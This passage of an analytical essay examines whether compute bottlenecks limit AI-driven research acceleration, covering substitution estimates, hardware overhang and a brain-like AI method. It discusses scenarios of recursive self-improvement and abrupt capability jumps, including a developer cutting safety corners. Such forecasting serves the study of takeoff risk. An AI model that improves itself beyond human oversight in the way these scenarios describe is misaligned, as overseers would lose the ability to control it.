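Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computation got much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If firms respond to such a change by using far more computation per researcher, the two must be good substitutes. Their estimate of σ was 2.58.

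They then considered that experiments may have to grow with the models they are meant to improve, since a result from a small network is less useful for training an enormous one. When they measured experiments by how many near-frontier training runs a firm could afford for research, σ fell to about zero.

The table shows how much this matters. It starts from one unit of each input, gives both equal weight, and then increases the labour alone:

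| Estimate | σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research computation | 2.58 | 35 times | none |
| The same, with compute prices measured differently | 0.89 | 7 times | about 325 times |
| Near-frontier experiments | about 0 | no change | no change |

Whitfill and Wu included the middle estimate as a check and described it as similar to the first. It lies on the other side of 1 from the first, but a ceiling of 325 might be too high to matter much in practice.

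The estimate near zero seems to fit the logic of research on large models better, but the data behind it are poor. The study has 27 observations, one for each firm and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always one-third of training computation. That fixes in advance the number of near-frontier experiments, whose changes they wanted to study. They acknowledge that this assumption could make the result badly wrong. Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computation in 2024 on experiments and other work outside the final training runs, a very different ratio from the one they assumed.

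It is also hard to know where the ceiling is. One critic imagines a world with the same chips as ours but a single AI researcher, who thinks ten times more slowly than ordinary people. If economists there assumed the two inputs were in balance and chose a σ of 0.5, they would calculate that billions of brilliant researchers could at most double the speed of progress. Our world has only thousands of researchers, and its progress is surely more than twice as fast. We could be making the same mistake.

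Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats the need for experiments as one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could improve itself ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson think better algorithms may offer a way round this, by reducing the compute each experiment needs so that a laboratory can run more of them on the same machines. This works if researchers can keep learning from models of a given ability. But if each experiment has to be close in size to the best current model, better algorithms don't help, because developers use the same efficiency gains to train a more powerful model. Whitfill and Wu make this point in a footnote, and whether experiments have to be that large is probably the main question the two sides need to settle.

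*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, calls the evidence on substitution between researchers and computation inconclusive. It proposes that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of each, then compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

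The paper also estimates that AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips only if each additional point on Epoch AI's index of model ability raised AI developers' research productivity by 15%. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity over a period when the index rose by about 16 points. Even that gain, which the paper treats as exaggerated, works out at only 9% a point. The gain per point seems to be rising, so the threshold may not be far away.

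But an acceleration might produce steady gains faster without producing breakthroughs. Suppose that training involves two processes that each use half the computation, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI eliminates all the computation in that process, training will still need half as much computation as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with tasks where a program can check the result quickly, such as making code run faster. They think it could remain less useful for finding a major new idea.

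An experiment at METR supports the same conclusion. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while human contributors kept finding more at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' result comes from a single run, and later models may well do better.

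This weakens the argument that faster machines are useless when a method is missing, though it doesn't show that an idea will come once computation is cheap enough. If price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, a laboratory on the same budget can run almost 30 times as many experiments of a given size after ten years. If a lack of experiments limits discovery, cheaper hardware brings the missing idea closer, although nobody can say by how many years.

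### What a late idea would find

Computers keep improving while people look for the idea. If the computation that a given sum buys grows 1.4-fold a year, it grows about 840-fold (1.4^20) in 20 years. If the new method needs only as much computation as it would have needed at the start, most of that power is a hardware overhang. In chess, hippke measured an overhang of up to about ten years of hardware progress.

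Suppose a program does the work of one excellent researcher on a machine that costs $20 billion a year. If somebody writes it today, that budget pays for one copy. Two years later it pays for two, and society has some time to see what is happening. If nobody writes the program until 20 years from now, the first developer can immediately run 840 copies for the same money, or one copy for $24 million a year.

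Shulman and Sandberg's main argument in their talk is that optimists about software should expect human-level AI early, on machines that can barely run it. Hardware growth would then limit its growth at first. Pessimists should expect it late, with so much spare computation that it could multiply or speed up almost at once. Sandberg found it hard to see how anyone could coherently argue that it would arrive both late and smoothly.

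He thought the late case was more dangerous. After decades of disappointment, few people would be prepared for a sudden success, and the first developer would have a strong incentive to cut corners on safety. He considered slowing Moore's law, but doubted anybody would want to. He also considered working harder on brain emulation, which might arrive while computation was still scarce, but a delay in neuroscience would create the same overhang.

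The conclusion follows if the last missing insight turns a poor system into a human-level one. If AI needs ten insights, and each makes systems noticeably better, human-level AI could arrive late but still gradually, because people would use the spare computation as soon as the earlier insights made it useful.

The size of the overhang also depends on why an idea comes late. If researchers happened to overlook it, hardware has been accumulating in the meantime and the overhang is large. But if they couldn't have found it without experiments that only recently became affordable, the idea arrives at about the same time as the hardware it needs. Sutton's history also suggests that successful methods tend to use all the computation available, which again leaves little to spare.

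An early arrival could also be abrupt. Shulman and Sandberg expected it to be gradual because new chips take time to build. Eth and Davidson argue that AI that fully automated AI research might, by improving software alone, produce dramatically more advanced systems within months on fixed hardware. The same 840-fold gain would take about six years if algorithms improved threefold a year, and less if automated researchers sped up that improvement. Whether they could do so depends on how far they can replace experiments, so the uncertainty about σ also affects this dispute.

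It isn't obvious whether an idea that came in 2026 would count as early or late. Present methods already use the largest machines, which leaves little overhang for them. But a method as efficient as the brain would be very late, because Colossus 2 does as much useful arithmetic as about 445,000 human brains, using Cotra's estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second for each brain.

### Byrnes's brain-like method

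Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2025 that somebody will probably find such a method. He doesn't expect language models ever to do things like founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. People do this with a brain whose design has to fit in a fairly small genome. With the same brain design, people also invented farming and rockets, which evolution could not have prepared them for. Byrnes concludes that the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, uses a fairly simple learning method that no one yet understands.

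He usually guesses that powerful AI of this kind is 5 to 25 years away. He expects that a single gaming graphics card will then be enough to train a human-level mind from scratch and to run it. He thinks training would take a thousandth or less of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. Even if those models took ten times as much computation as GPT-3, a thousandth of that is about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, or seven seconds on Colossus 2 if the work can be split up.

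On this view, the overhang already exists and is enormous. A small group could very quickly go from an unimpressive program to one far beyond human ability. Limits on large data centres would not prevent this, because the important work is small experiments that researchers publish openly.

If the method would be worth so much, why has nobody found it? Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when people could have had them years before, but he gives a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also points to mathematics, where a short proof can take decades to find. His answer is fair, because a search through all possible programs covers only about 60 bits in a supercomputer-year. A method could be simple enough to describe on one page and still be far too long to find by brute force.

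Byrnes's hardware estimate is harder to defend. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses. As one of his readers objected, if each corresponds to one 8-bit parameter, the network needs 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of a 32-gigabyte gaming card. Byrnes could still be right if most synapses are redundant or do something that a chip can do more compactly, but we can't tell without knowing the method. Other readers doubt that a small genome implies a simple brain, since much of the brain's structure may come from how the body develops.

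Several designs have also matched the transformer in recent years without clearly beating it. One reader took this as a sign that most of the gain comes from scale, whatever the design. Another replied that all these designs may share the same weakness. The evidence fits both explanations, because nobody has tested a method that works the way Byrnes thinks the cortex does.

A new method might also arrive less suddenly than Byrnes expects. The first version would probably be incomplete and inefficient, and developers might combine it with language models long before it could replace them. Language models might even help discover it. Byrnes expects them to be useful in the way search engines and programming tools are, and he thinks the danger after the discovery would be much the same either way.

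Some of his doubts about language models already look too strong. He wrote that imitating human text naturally limits them to existing human knowledge. Astra has since settled Erdős's question from 1931, so training with a checker seems to have taken such models beyond imitation, at least in mathematics. The result is little evidence that they could found a company, because that task has no comparable checker.

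The overhang also depends on whether the new method suits existing hardware. Chipmakers have spent years designing chips for the large, regular multiplications that transformers need. If a brain-like method uses sparse and irregular connections instead, a chip may spend most of its time fetching data, and a data centre with the nominal computing power of hundreds of thousands of brains may in practice match far fewer. Hooker's hardware lottery would then delay the new method until a suitable chip was built, as it once delayed neural networks.
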